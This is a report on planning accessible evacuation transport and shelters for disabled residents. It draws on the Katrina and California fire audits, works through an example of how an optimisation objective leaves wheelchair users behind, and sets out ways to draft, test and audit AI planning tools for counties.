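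Hurricane Ida arrived too quickly to test whether those changes were enough. Gustav had formed a week before it struck Louisiana, but Ida became a tropical storm on 26 August 2021 and came ashore on 29 August. Mayor LaToya Cantrell said there was too little time to make the highways one-way, and she ordered only people living outside the levees to leave. The city did not run its assisted evacuation before the storm. If buses from other states still need 72 hours, officials would have had to order them on 26 August. According to Kailes, disabled people in Louisiana told a national hotline that they had no way to leave and were preparing to stay.

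Before Hurricane Ida, the owner of seven Louisiana nursing homes moved more than 800 residents to a warehouse. Conditions there became so bad that the state had to rescue them, and several residents died.

An evacuation plan needs a smaller version for fast storms that local drivers can carry out in a day. Drivers might take people who depend on electricity to a nearby strong building with a generator, and make long coach journeys only when a storm gives more warning.

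### What a usable transport plan contains

After Katrina, the US transportation department's *State and Local Evacuation Plan Assessment* rated more than three-quarters of Gulf Coast plans very effective at requiring detailed procedures, and the same proportion very effective at requiring exercises and updates. But a federal review of state and city plans across the country, which Styron summarises in *Including People with Disabilities in Emergency Planning*, found that most did not address how disabled people would evacuate. Many assigned the task to another organisation without checking that it could do it. A plan can require good procedures and still leave the responsible department without buses, as happened to Bradberry's.

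There is little research on what works instead. The National Council on Disability's *Effective Emergency Management* (2009) reported a lack of studies validating best practice, and Kailes, a disability policy consultant, knows of no definitive work on transport. Her checklist draws on years of reviewing plans, and most of its items correspond to failures in Louisiana. That is a reason to take it seriously, even though nobody has compared counties that follow it with counties that don't.

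Planners should start with the vehicles, counting the wheelchair spaces with working straps and checking every lift daily. Kailes cites an estimate that a 50-seat bus will take only 30 to 40 evacuees with luggage when some of them use wheelchairs. Call-takers need to ask how large a person's wheelchair is and whether the person can move to an ordinary seat, because those who can move may be able to leave in a taxi.

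Contractors often promise the same vehicles to several customers. A company with ten lift vans might agree to send eight to a group of nursing homes, six to a hospital and ten to the county. Each contract would look adequate on its own, but the company would have promised 24 vans. A language model could quickly compare the contracts and list every company that appears more than once. The county would first have to persuade the homes and the hospital to share their contracts.

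Drivers need training, contracts that describe their emergency duties, and substitutes for those who cannot come. In New Orleans, about 15% of drivers volunteered. At that rate, a county that needed 13 drivers would have to ask about 85. It would do better to ask its drivers now what would keep them at home, and offer to evacuate their families first if the reason is concern for them. Drivers also need a pass for roadblocks. Before Katrina, some drivers who took disabled evacuees to Baton Rouge could not return for a second trip because the state had closed the inbound roads.

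Many people who cannot drive also cannot walk a mile to a pick-up point, so some vehicles have to collect people at home. Residents need one telephone number that does not change, and someone has to call them back to say when the vehicle will arrive or that none is coming. A person who learns in time that no van is available can still ring a neighbour. Kailes recommends telling callers to look for another way out while they wait.

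Disabled evacuees need their equipment to travel with them, because a woman who reaches a shelter without her wheelchair will need help with things she could do alone at home. The federal review found that most plans also failed to keep disabled people with their relatives and carers. New Orleans planned better for pets before Hurricane Gustav. It arranged for an animal welfare charity to meet evacuees and hand out carriers, and none of the people surveyed expressed concern about their animals' care. An equally specific agreement with a medical equipment supplier might work as well for wheelchairs and oxygen.

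The plan also has to cover the journey home. Almost 70% of those surveyed after Gustav rated their return as good or better, but some came back to houses without electricity or food. One said there were no return buses for people with special needs. Contracts should therefore include the return journey, and somebody should confirm that a ventilator user's home has power before they set off.

#### California's missing agreements

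The California State Auditor reported in December 2019 that none of the three counties it audited had made an agreement for accessible transport. Each expected its emergency operations centre to find vehicles once a disaster began. Cal OES had already written a sample agreement for them that sets out who may activate it, how quickly the provider must respond and how many vehicles the provider can supply.

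First responders in all three counties said accessible vehicles were scarce during the fires. A sheriff's sergeant in Ventura said the Thomas Fire had not required any, but that he would have struggled to provide them. In Butte and Sonoma, some organisations that serve disabled people said demand had overwhelmed the help available. Agreements do not increase the number of vans, and Butte's chief administrator relied on help from the rest of the state for large disasters. But that help takes time to arrive, and a wildfire may allow only an hour or two.

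The Times of San Diego (2025) reported that Anthony Mitchell Sr. and his son Justin, who had cerebral palsy, died in Altadena during the Eaton fire while waiting for help to evacuate. They would have needed a suitable vehicle to reach their door early, and a dispatcher who knew whether one was coming. A bus at a pick-up point would probably not have helped them. A transport agreement might not have saved them either, because a van could also have been caught in traffic or smoke.

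### How models decide whom to move

An evacuation simulation gives each household a departure time and a route, and each road a capacity. A queue forms when more vehicles arrive than a road can carry. In the simplest case, 6,000 cars leaving by one road that carries 1,500 an hour need four hours. Planners call this the clearance time and subtract it from the time they expect the danger to arrive to decide when to order the evacuation.

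Estimates of how long an evacuation will take depend on which people the model includes. Before Katrina, Alabama relied on Army Corps of Engineers studies that were about five years old. They gave clearance times of 22 to 24 hours for two coastal counties but left out perhaps 100,000 tourists. State officials allowed 26 to 28 hours, which their director called "a best guess". Adding hours is a reasonable correction for missing tourists, who have cars and add to the traffic, but it doesn't help households without cars.

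#### Ten drivers and 1,200 people

The planner specifies what an optimisation program can vary, what limits it must stay within and what counts as best. This last choice, the objective, can determine who is left behind.

Suppose ten drivers have three hours and each round trip takes one hour, so the county has 30 trips. A bus carries 40 people, and a lift van carries five wheelchair users. Of 1,200 residents without cars, 1,150 can board a bus and 50 need a van. If b is the number of bus trips and v the number of van trips, a program told to move as many people as possible will maximise

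min(40b, 1,150) + min(5v, 50), where b + v ≤ 30.

It will choose 29 bus trips, enough for everyone who can board a bus, and use the remaining trip for a van. That moves 1,155 people, or 96%, but only five of the 50 wheelchair users. The table compares this with two other rules.

| Rule | Bus trips | Van trips | Bus passengers moved | Wheelchair users moved | Total moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
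| Move the most people | 29 | 1 | 1,150 | 5 | 1,155 |
| Move at least 75% of each group | 22 | 8 | 880 | 40 | 920 |
| Move all wheelchair users first | 20 | 10 | 800 | 50 | 850 |

The program schedules vans last because a van trip adds only five people to the total, while a bus trip adds up to 40. It does not rank people by whether they use a wheelchair. An official who saw only "96% evacuated" would probably be pleased. A subgroup test, which reports each group's result separately, would show 100% for one group and 10% for the other.

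Taking the wheelchair users first leaves 350 other people behind, some of whom may be frail or have small children. The first rule moves 305 more people, which is a fair argument for it. People who can board a bus are more likely to find another way out, perhaps in a neighbour's car, but the program would still choose the bus unless the difference were very large. If 60% of bus passengers and 10% of wheelchair users could escape without the county's help, a full bus would save 16 people from being stranded and a van 4.5. The van would save more only if almost 89% of bus passengers could manage alone. Anyone who thinks it wrong to leave 45 of the 50 wheelchair users behind therefore has to defend that view on grounds of fairness or disability law, and build it into the program as a rule.

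The county would do better to avoid the choice by finding three more drivers. Moving everyone takes 39 trips, 29 by bus and ten by van, which 13 drivers could make in three hours. A program that maximises the total does not show the shortage of drivers, because it always returns a plan that looks good.

A minimum-coverage rule makes the shortage visible. If the planner requires the program to move everyone in both groups, the program will find no solution with 30 trips and can report that it is nine trips short. Moving 90% of each group takes 35 trips, or 12 drivers. With 30 trips, the highest coverage that both groups can reach is about 77%. A county that runs this calculation in the spring has months to find three more drivers. During the fire, the software should still offer the best plan for the drivers who turned up and clearly show how many people in each group it leaves behind.

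Planners should also test the assumptions, which are generous in this example. Loading and securing five wheelchairs takes time, and if a van trip took 90 minutes, the county would need 44 hours of driving and at least 15 drivers. Better vehicles could reduce that number, and buying or hiring the right buses would help more than any refinement of the program. If every bus had a ramp and two wheelchair spaces in place of four seats, and the 50 wheelchair users could reach the stops, 11 drivers could move everyone in 32 trips.

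The order of the trips matters if the danger arrives early. If the road closed after two hours, sending the buses first would have moved 800 people but no wheelchair users, while sending the vans first would have moved 450 people, including all 50 wheelchair users. Since nobody knows exactly when a road will close, planners could start both at once and send the vans to the most dangerous streets.

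The arithmetic is the same whether a spreadsheet or an advanced AI tool does it. A county could test whether its planners would catch the problem by giving them the 96% plan in an exercise and seeing whether anyone asks about the vans.

### Shelters

New Orleans turned down buses because it had nowhere to send them, so a transport plan needs to include a shelter that its passengers can use. US disability law requires public shelters to be accessible, which in practice means cots at a suitable height, toilets and showers with room for a wheelchair, and routes that a blind person can follow.

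FEMA expects 10% to 15% of evacuees to need a public shelter. Sonoma's plan assumed that fewer than 10% would, and that 20% to 25% of those would have access and functional needs. In an evacuation of 100,000 people, shelters would have to accommodate fewer than 2,500 people with such needs under Sonoma's assumptions, but 3,750 if 15% of evacuees came and 25% of them had such needs. In the 2017 fires, more people came to Sonoma's shelters than the county had estimated, and they overwhelmed its staff. Sonoma ran short of accessible showers, and Ventura ran short of accessible cots, which some people need in order to lie down. Butte was also short of showers and offered disabled evacuees rides to other shelters to wash.

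Power is more urgent, because someone who depends on a breathing machine cannot stay in a shelter without a generator. The Superdome lost electricity on the day Katrina struck and its plumbing the next day, and officials had to move people with medical needs to an arena next door. If staff turn away a person who needs power or send them to hospital, that person takes up an ambulance and a bed, and may be no safer, given how many people died in and around Louisiana's hospitals and nursing homes. A generator and a nurse would often be enough to keep them at the shelter.

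Planners can easily forget interpreters because a shelter can open without them. The federal review after Katrina found that most plans did not require shelters to communicate in ways that deaf or blind people, or people with cognitive disabilities, could use. A deaf evacuee may miss the bus home if staff only announce it aloud. Staff can write announcements on a board and use a language model to translate them. A video link to a sign language interpreter depends on the internet connection, so the county should also know which interpreters live nearby.

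Bad shelters also make the next evacuation harder. Of the people who commented on their shelter after Gustav, 72 were negative and 54 positive. Several felt the staff did not want them there, and older people asked for beds they could get in and out of. One evacuee said he would stay at home next time. A public chatbot could direct evacuees to the most suitable shelter, but only if someone has visited each building, tried the toilets and the ramp, and recorded how long the generator will run.

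## Writing the plan with a language model

In an emergency, staff can use an agreement for lift vans or accessible cots only if they can find it in the plan and know whom to call. A language model can write a complete emergency operations plan within minutes, but the plan may contain no such agreement. Local governments were producing plans without these agreements long before they had AI.

### Ventura's separate plan

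In May 2016 Ventura County wrote a separate plan for access and functional needs. Three years later it cited this plan to the California State Auditor as evidence that it had prepared adequately. The plan referred readers to the county's warning, evacuation and shelter plans for fuller arrangements, but the county had finished none of them by October 2019. A shelter manager looking for instructions during the Thomas Fire would have been referred to an unfinished plan.

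The county had also promised that the group of representatives who worked on this plan would make sure all the county's emergency plans were inclusive, but the group didn't work on any other plans.

Cal OES reviewed Ventura's plans in 2016 and advised the county to spread the contents of the separate plan throughout its emergency operations plan. The county had not done so by the time of the audit. Cal OES gives every county the same advice in its training course, probably because an official opening a shelter at night will read the shelter annex and may not know that another document covers evacuees who use wheelchairs.

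### Portland's outdated plans

The Portland City Auditor's *Emergency Management* (2021) compared the Oregon city's plans with federal guidance on disability law. Five of the nine plans were out of date by their own schedules, and the earthquake plan dated from 2012. FEMA advises reviewing every part of a plan at least every two years, but the city had updated only one of the nine in that time. The emergency management bureau typically had one planner, who often had to work on other projects instead.

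The auditors also found that, in planning for evacuations, the city had not worked out how to identify the people who would need help, or how to pass on their requests if the 911 system was overloaded. It had no arrangements for moving people with their wheelchairs and medical equipment, or for making sure they reached an accessible place. It also had not decided who would drive them if first responders and TriMet, the regional transit agency, were busy. Some plans did not reflect the city's agreement that Multnomah County would lead on shelters. Mary Hull Caballero, the city auditor, told the broadcaster OPB that the plans were "too vague" and "too superficial for actual use".

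The pandemic had already exposed one of the gaps. When the city opened its emergency coordination centre in 2020, it had no plan for identifying what disabled residents needed, and the centre's first staff included no disability advocates. Advocates said they had to push to be included.

Jonna Papaefthimiou, the bureau's interim director, and Mayor Ted Wheeler agreed that many plans needed updating but strongly disputed that the city had put lives at risk. They pointed out that the bureau received less than 0.1% of the city's budget and that the pandemic had pulled all its staff from their usual work. They also listed services the bureau had provided, such as safety videos in 27 languages and accessible formats. The staff shortage is a fair explanation for the gaps, but it would not help a resident waiting for a lift van after an earthquake.

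Portland's officials also disagreed about whether disability needs a separate plan. The auditor wanted the bureau to write a plan, with milestones, for complying with disability law. The bureau replied that this work was "not a special project" and belonged in its general planning. Cal OES had told Ventura much the same. The city's equity office wanted a full-time expert with the authority to maintain disability plans and check all the others. A separate plan is easier for one person to maintain and for advocates to examine.

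A language model could make this choice less important. The county could put its arrangements in the relevant annexes, then have a model copy every passage about a particular group, such as deaf residents, into one document for advocates to read. If that document were only three lines long, the advocates would quickly see that the plan included too little for that group.

### How a model drafts a plan

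The planner usually gives the model a template of headings along with the old plan, local data and instructions. If the files are too long for the model to handle at once, retrieval software divides them into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then selects the passages closest in meaning to the section the planner has requested. The model uses these to write the section one word or part of a word at a time, choosing likely continuations.

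*Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025) describes retrieval as one of several ways to connect language models to emergency data. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory produced the study for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), FEMA's parent department. The study calls poor data management a persistent obstacle because agencies keep information in separate systems that do not work together. A model drafting a transport annex cannot retrieve a van contract that exists only on paper in the social services office. Barr and colleagues used a generative AI tool for parts of the report, then reviewed and edited the text.

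#### Likely faults

This way of working leads to several faults, although tests are needed to show how often they occur with current models. One is that a model may copy omissions from the old plan into the new one. Butte County's 2011 plan for warnings did not mention the federal alert system that the county later acquired. A model that relied only on that plan would have produced tidier instructions for the older phone system. A strong model would probably suggest adding the federal system, but it could not point out that the county's staff had never tested the software, because nobody had written that down.

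Models may also use standard phrases where a plan needs a commitment. Such phrases are common in public plans. In its recovery framework after the 2017 fires, Sonoma County said it would have contracts for essential resources in place to the extent possible. A model trained on many documents like this is likely to write something similar if the files it is given contain no contract.

If the planner insists on details, the model may invent a van company, a phone number or an agreement. Checking a sample of the draft is weak protection. If a draft contains 200 statements about vehicles, suppliers and contacts, and four are false, a planner who checks 50 at random has a 31% chance of finding none of the four. Checking all 200 would take days of phone calls and use up some of the time the model saved.

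A plan with these faults could still pass a review. If reviewers check plans against a list of required topics, a planner can give the same list to the model, which will write a paragraph on each. The review then measures how well the model followed the list. Ventura's 2016 plan might also have passed such a review, since it covered warnings, evacuation and shelter by referring to plans the county had not yet finished.

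#### Likely gains

Faster writing could matter a great deal to an office like Portland's. Suppose one planner needs 12 weeks to revise a plan: four for writing and eight for meetings and checking facts. Nine plans take 108 weeks, slightly more than the two years that FEMA recommends. If a model cuts the writing to one week per plan, they take 81 weeks. The planner still has eight weeks per plan for meetings and checking facts, and she finishes 23 weeks before the two years are up, provided she isn't assigned to another project.

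Finding conflicts is a more promising use than drafting, because all the necessary information is in the documents. A model could collect every statement about who runs Portland's shelters and flag the plans that contradict the agreement with the county. It could also flag the mismatch between the city's prepared alert messages and its communications procedures, another inconsistency the auditors found. In Ventura, it could have listed every reference to an unfinished plan. A person can check each result in a minute by opening the two documents.

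A model can also check a plan for missing groups. An article on PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, suggests using AI to check that planners have represented the whole community. In California, a model could compare each annex with the groups listed in state law and flag, for example, that the shelter annex contains nothing about people who are homeless. The model should not fill the gap itself, because if it adds a sentence about homeless people, the next check will find nothing wrong even though nobody has arranged anything for them.

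NIST, the US agency for measurement and standards, has a project to develop and validate by 2026 at least three AI methods for analysing technical texts on resilience planning, with human experts involved at important stages. Such validation would show how many real conflicts and gaps a model misses, and how many of the ones it reports are false alarms.

### FEMA's drafting pilot

FEMA's own experiment, the Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC), concerned hazard mitigation plans rather than emergency operations plans. In a mitigation plan, a local government identifies its natural hazards and chooses long-term measures to reduce the damage, such as raising houses above flood level. Officials use an emergency operations plan to respond once a flood begins.

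FEMA chose this kind of plan, according to its *Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC) Pilot Project*, because local governments need an approved mitigation plan to receive money from certain grant programmes, and many find producing one burdensome. Two of those programmes allocated more than $3 billion in the 2023 fiscal year. FEMA hoped that faster drafting would leave communities more time to consult the public and choose good projects.

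The pilot covered two FEMA regions, II and VI, which include New York, New Jersey, Texas and Louisiana. FEMA selected them because their communities were diverse and had reached different stages of planning. Local officials were to take online training and then use PARC and other approved AI tools, which drew on public FEMA documents and existing mitigation plans. Officials would add local population and environmental data, and a person would review the output. NACo's *Department of Homeland Security unveils new Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, a summary for county governments, adds that the tool would help identify risks and develop strategies. PARC was one of three DHS pilots with a combined cost of about $5 million, according to FEDagent's *DHS Announces AI Roadmap, Pilot Projects*.

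DHS announced in October 2024 that all three pilots had been successful. Its published finding for FEMA's pilot was that improving users' understanding of AI and getting feedback from communities "is an important first step". This is sensible, but the finding includes no figures for hours saved, errors found or plans approved. FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order* concluded that FEMA still seemed to be at a preliminary stage. MeriTalk (2024) reported that DHS had completed only the first phase of the pilots.

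In January 2025, DHS released a playbook for state and local governments that included the pilot as a case study (DHS, 2025). Three months later, FEMA suspended Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities, one of the two grant programmes it had cited as a reason to write mitigation plans. It also changed its requirements for those plans, according to the American Planning Association's *Federal Impacts*. It is unclear whether any community finished a plan with PARC or whether FEMA continued the project. DHS continued to fund research into AI for emergency managers, including the study by Barr and colleagues.

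Even good results would apply only partly to emergency operations plans. Mitigation planning draws heavily on public information, such as flood maps and records of past damage, while a transport annex depends on driver rosters and contracts that few counties publish. There are also many mitigation plans to learn from, since more than 25,600 local governments had current ones by the end of 2024, according to FEMA's *Resilience Rising* (2025). Engineers may also catch an error in a mitigation plan before anyone builds the project, whereas a wrong phone number in a transport annex may go unnoticed until somebody dials it during a fire.

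### Which disabilities models mention

*Who Gets Left Behind?* (Dash, Bangera and colleagues, 2025) tested which disabilities language models mention when asked general questions about accessibility. OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 generated 50 questions, such as how to design public spaces for people with different disabilities, and two people discarded 15 of them. The researchers then asked 17 models the remaining 35. They divided disabilities into nine categories and gave each answer a coverage score, which was the share of those categories it mentioned.

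Average coverage ranged from 0.435 for a small Qwen model to 0.638 for GPT-4.1, or about four to six of the nine categories per answer. Larger models did not always score higher. The Llama model with one billion parameters scored 0.581, while the one with eight billion scored 0.508.

Some models mentioned vision in more than 90% of their answers, and most did well on hearing and mobility. Speech impairments rarely appeared in more than 30% of a model's answers, and models also tended to neglect developmental conditions and mental health. A plan that overlooks speech impairments might tell every resident who needs a van to phone a single number, which would be little help to someone whose speech the call-taker cannot understand.

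The scores probably understate what a planner could get from a model today. All 17 models are now old, and the researchers limited answers to 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 words, which leaves little room to cover nine categories. GPT-4.1 ranked first, but it also helped to judge the answers. To guard against a judge's bias, the researchers had two models score each answer independently and measured how far they agreed.

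As a simple remedy, Dash and colleagues suggest including the nine categories in the instructions. A planner should do this anyway, and add limited English and lack of transport, which are not among the nine. But the paper's scoring of detail also shows how easily a model can satisfy a test of inclusion. Dash and colleagues scored the depth of each mention from 0 to 3. Their example of a 3 is a single sentence listing four aids for blind and partially sighted people, including tactile maps and braille devices, and a county could put that sentence in its shelter annex without owning any of the aids.

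This test covered general knowledge, so it cannot show how well models write emergency plans. A county could learn more by asking several models to revise an old annex whose faults are already on record, such as Butte's 2011 plan for warnings. People would then count the faults that remained and the false statements the models had added.

### One sentence and its replacement

A typical sentence in an evacuation annex is "The county will coordinate accessible transport for residents who need it." Nobody could object to it, and nobody could act on it. A hypothetical county might replace it with this:

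> When the county issues an evacuation warning, the duty officer phones the Valley Transit dispatcher on the 24-hour number in Appendix C. Under its 2026 agreement, Valley Transit provides six lift vans, each with room for two wheelchairs, and keeps nine trained drivers on call. The vans start work within 60 minutes. If fewer than six are running by then, the duty officer asks the neighbouring county for four more, which arrive three hours after the call.

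Planners can use these details to calculate whether the arrangement is adequate. Suppose 60 wheelchair users need a van, a round trip takes 90 minutes and the road will probably close six hours after the warning. In the five hours they have, the six vans can make three round trips each and move 36 people in total. The other 24 stay behind even if everything goes as planned, because the duty officer calls the neighbouring county only if Valley Transit falls short.

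If the duty officer makes both calls at the start, the neighbour's four vans have three hours, enough to make two trips each and move another 16 people, leaving eight still to move. If he waits an hour before making the second call, the vans can make only one trip each, leaving 16. The county therefore needs to change the instruction and find two more local vans, and readers could not have worked this out from the original sentence. The extra vans could move 12 people in three trips each.

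The differences between the two versions can serve as a list of checks.

| Check | Answer in the longer version | How a person can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts, and when? | The duty officer, at the evacuation warning | Ask the officer on duty tonight |
| Who provides the vehicles? | Valley Transit | Read the signed agreement and its expiry date |
| How many people fit? | 12 wheelchair users at a time | Test the lifts and ask who else has booked the vans |
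| Who drives? | Nine drivers on call, of whom six must come | Phone them on a Sunday evening |
| How soon do they start? | Within 60 minutes | Time a drill at night |
| Is that enough? | 36 of 60 people in six hours | Compare it with the latest estimate of need |
| What if it fails? | Four vans, three hours after the call | Ask the neighbouring county whether it may need them itself |

The original sentence fails every check, and the longer version still has gaps that the Portland auditors would have noticed. It omits how residents ask for a van when 911 is overloaded, whether their medical equipment travels with them, and which accessible shelter the vans go to. A reviewer should add those three questions to the list.

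A second model can do much of the review. For each check, it should quote the sentence that contains the answer or report that there is none, without rewriting anything. It can also do the arithmetic and compare the figures with the agreement and the other annexes. It needs the signed agreement because the draft alone is enough to check that the number six is used consistently, but not that Valley Transit promised six vans.

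The checks can also lead the drafting model to invent answers, since a made-up company with six vans would satisfy most of them on paper. This would be worse than the original vague sentence, because a careful reader of that sentence may ask where the vans will come from, while an invented company would hide the problem until the duty officer dials the number. Planners should therefore instruct the model to leave a marked blank wherever the files contain no answer. They can then use the blanks as a list of phone calls to make before the fire season.

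Only people can do the work in the table's last column, but nearly a quarter of local emergency management agencies have no dedicated staff, according to figures cited by Greenberg and Anderson. The officials they interviewed doubted AI's accuracy and worried that it would weaken the knowledge and relationships their profession depends on. Phoning the dispatcher builds both. A part-time director with one free afternoon would do better to confirm the seven answers and put them on one page than to have a model write a hundred pages that nobody has time to check.

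## Buying, testing and auditing an AI planning tool

An AI planning tool is harder to check than a promise of vans with wheelchair lifts, which the county can confirm by phoning the company that made the promise. The salesperson may not know which residents the tool fails, and those residents may never learn that the county used it. The official who approves the purchase therefore needs written answers from the supplier and results from the county's own tests.

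Some tools never reach that official, because staff use language models through personal accounts. The Markle Foundation's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026) treats this as a sign of both risk and unmet demand. A manager can ask staff which tools they already use, without threatening punishment, and then check those tools as if they were new purchases.

### Questions for the supplier

The supplier should list every data source the tool uses, with its date, and say which residents each one leaves out. It is not enough for the supplier to say that the data are comprehensive. The county can check the answer by looking at what the tool shows for a few places it knows well, such as a block of accessible flats or a farmworkers' camp where many people speak Mixtec. If the tool shows no disabled residents in the flats, the supplier must explain why.

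For a tool that recommends routes, vehicles or an order of visits, the supplier should also state in one sentence what the program maximises or minimises. In the earlier example with ten drivers, the objective "move the most people" left 45 of 50 wheelchair users behind. The buyer should ask whether county staff can set a minimum for each group themselves. If only the supplier's engineers can change the objective, staff who need a change during a fire will have to contact them first.

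Jensen and colleagues found that about 78% of the products in their market study need a continuous internet connection, 11% tolerate short interruptions and 10% work fully offline. Losing the connection matters little for a map used to plan ahead, but a great deal for a translation tool used in a shelter. Even with a working local connection, a tool may not work, because most of these products run on the supplier's servers, which can fail or become overloaded. The figures come from public information, so some products may have an offline mode that isn't mentioned on their websites. The buyer can check by switching off the connection during the sales demonstration and asking the salesperson to continue.

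Jensen and colleagues identified a potential privacy risk in 94% of products, meaning that these products handle sensitive data, such as a person's location or health records, not that anyone has misused them. Most products handle several kinds of sensitive data, and the combination makes the data dangerous for people with access and functional needs. For example, an address and a record of ventilator use together reveal the home of someone who cannot easily leave. The contract should specify who can see the data, when the supplier must delete them, and whether the supplier can use them to train other products.

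A certificate would not answer all these questions. Under ISO/IEC 42001, one of the two main standards for governing AI, an independent auditor can certify a company. But the certificate covers how the company manages its AI, and would not show whether its translator works in Hmong. The other standard, a risk management framework from NIST, has no certification, so nobody can formally verify a supplier's claim to follow it. Fewer than 1% of the products come with a claim to follow either standard, though some companies may follow one without advertising it.

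Cybersecurity certificates are more common, and about 60% of the companies publish some evidence of this kind. The certificates are useful but incomplete evidence of security, since some companies with recognised certificates have had confirmed breaches.

The buyer should also ask what else the county must buy and when technical help is available. Roughly one product in five is an add-on that needs another product to work, and only about a third of the companies advertise round-the-clock technical help. The supplier should also name counties that have used the tool in a real disaster. Nearly three-quarters of the products have documented use at several sites or in many countries, but the RAND team warns that wide use does not show that a product works well. The buyer may learn more by calling another county's emergency manager than by reading the brochure.

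### Testing each group separately

Suppose a county tests software that summarizes residents' text messages for its staff, translating them into English where necessary. Bilingual reviewers check 1,000 summaries.

| Language of message | Messages | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 950 | 941 | 99.1% |
| Other languages | 50 | 30 | 60.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 971 | 97.1% |

The supplier could truthfully advertise 97.1% accuracy. But the software is right only 60% of the time on messages in other languages, and the people who send those need it most, because staff could have read the English messages without help. Messages in other languages affect the overall score so little that it would still be 94.1% if the software failed on every one of them.

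A subgroup test reports the two shares separately, and the county may have to divide the groups further. If 30 of the 50 messages were in Spanish and 20 in Hmong, the software might have got 28 of the Spanish messages right (93%) and two of the Hmong ones (10%). It might be acceptable for Spanish with a person checking, but it would be useless for Hmong.

The reviewers should agree beforehand on what counts as a failure. Losing a request for help, reversing an instruction or naming the wrong street should count, but clumsy grammar doesn't have to. The reviewers should also compare the software with whatever the county would otherwise use, such as a telephone interpreter.

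#### How many trials are enough

Small groups produce small samples, and a poor tool can pass every trial in a small sample. If a tool fails at a true rate p, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tool that fails one time in ten has a 4% chance of passing 30 trials in a row. The table shows the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a tool passes every trial, at the usual 95% confidence level.

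| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For the larger samples, dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation. To show that a tool fails less than 1% of the time, a county needs about 300 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the county needs about 475 trials in total.

The trials also have to vary the way real messages do, because sending the same sentence 300 times shows only that the software can handle that sentence.

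Reviewing 300 messages at two minutes each takes ten hours per language, or 50 hours for five languages. That is too much for an office with one employee but reasonable for ten counties that share the work. States could do it for them, but according to Jensen and colleagues, only 3% of state emergency management offices make any AI resources available to local or tribal offices. The RAND team proposes a national clearinghouse that would evaluate products independently. Until one exists, a county can save effort by testing less where mistakes are less dangerous. Thirty trials may be enough for software that translates invitations to a planning meeting, but not for software that translates evacuation orders without a human check.

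#### Correct translations that staff cannot use

The county needs to test whether messages are usable and cover the right hazards, as well as whether they are accurate. In autumn 2019 Cal OES published sample emergency messages in 18 languages, but the California State Auditor found no key matching them to the English versions, so an official who could not read Armenian could not tell which Armenian message to send. All three sample messages telling people to stay indoors concerned a release of hazardous materials, so they did not fit a flood or an earthquake. The accompanying glossary did not translate "wildfire", although it did translate "mutual-aid agreement".

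These messages could have received full marks on a test of translation quality. The county should therefore time the people who will use a tool at 3 a.m. as they try to send a message with it.

### Paired calls: an audit of police dispatch

Some American emergency call centres already use AI to sort non-emergency calls. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models would prioritise a call differently because of who was involved. The method would suit many planning tools.

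The researchers wrote 15 pairs of emergency call transcripts. Both transcripts in a pair described the same incident, with one detail changed. In five pairs, one version mentioned Islamic dress or a Muslim name. In another five, one version described the suspect as a Black man. In the last five, a person's gender was switched. The researchers gave each transcript to 11 models in English and Mandarin Chinese, 30 times in each language, and collected 19,800 answers.

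Each model assigned each call a priority from 1 (no police officer needed) to 5 (most urgent). The researchers subtracted the average priority of one version from that of the other, so a difference of one means that the detail moved the call by one level on average.

The models were consistent in the six scenarios where the call described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage situation. The average size of the difference there was 0.015. In the other nine, where the right priority was less obvious, it was 0.207, and these nine produced all 34 differences of half a level or more. A county that tested a tool only on dramatic emergencies could miss most of the inconsistency.

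Averages hid the effect of language too.

| Detail changed | Average size of difference, English | Average size of difference, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic dress or Muslim name | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Suspect described as Black | 0.109 | 0.055 |
| All | 0.133 | 0.128 |

In Mandarin, the effect of gender roughly doubled and the effect of race halved, but a buyer who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the language hardly matters.

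The direction of the effect also varied. A sign that the man was Muslim raised the priority of a call about an abandoned bag on the subway by 0.385 in English, and lowered the priority of a call about a man loitering near a monument by 0.233. When a caller who had been followed home described the man as Black, the models lowered the English call's priority by 0.22 on average, so the caller might have waited longer for help. The average effect was about eight times as large for the most affected model (from DeepSeek) as for the least affected (from Meta).

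Guey and colleagues measured consistency, not correctness, so a model could have passed while giving every call the wrong priority. The Mandarin transcripts also had Chinese street names and institutions, so some of the differences between languages may come from the setting rather than the language. Newer versions have replaced many of the eleven models.

The sample is also smaller than it looks. The researchers ran ten combinations of opening and closing remarks three times each, with the models set to answer with as little randomness as possible. Repeating an identical call under these settings adds little information, so 30 clean runs provide closer to ten runs' worth of evidence. The significance tests still counted all 30, which makes individual results look more certain than they are. The contrast between clear and ambiguous calls is more reliable because it appears across many scenarios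 and models.

#### Adapting the test to disability

The audit did not test disability, and a county that wanted to do so would need to change the design. Race and religion should not affect a call's priority, so the ideal result for those tests is no difference between the paired calls. But a tool that ranks evacuation requests should give a call higher priority when the caller says that she uses a wheelchair and the lift has stopped working. If it gives the same priority to an otherwise identical call without those details, it has failed the test.

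The county should write some pairs of test messages where the answer ought to change and others where it ought to stay the same. Someone who mentions a ventilator with two hours of battery should move up the list. Someone who writes in Hmong, or whose message has the short, unusual phrasing of a person using a speech device, should get the same priority as a neighbour who reports the same facts in fluent English. Planners may not know how people with these needs would describe an emergency, so those people should help write the messages.

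### Exercises with disabled residents

In many emergency exercises, volunteers play the people who need help. If the van's lift jams, an actor in a borrowed wheelchair can stand up, and probably will, to keep the exercise on time. The county will see what happens after a lift jams if the person in the wheelchair cannot stand.

In an inclusive exercise, disabled residents take part as themselves, with their own phones, equipment and carers. A county might invite eight people and send a test alert at some point during an agreed week. They then do what they would do in a real emergency, such as asking the county's chatbot where to go, requesting a van, travelling to the shelter and trying to use the bathroom. Observers record how long each stage takes and where people get stuck. Halfway through, the organisers disconnect the AI tool to see whether staff can continue without it.

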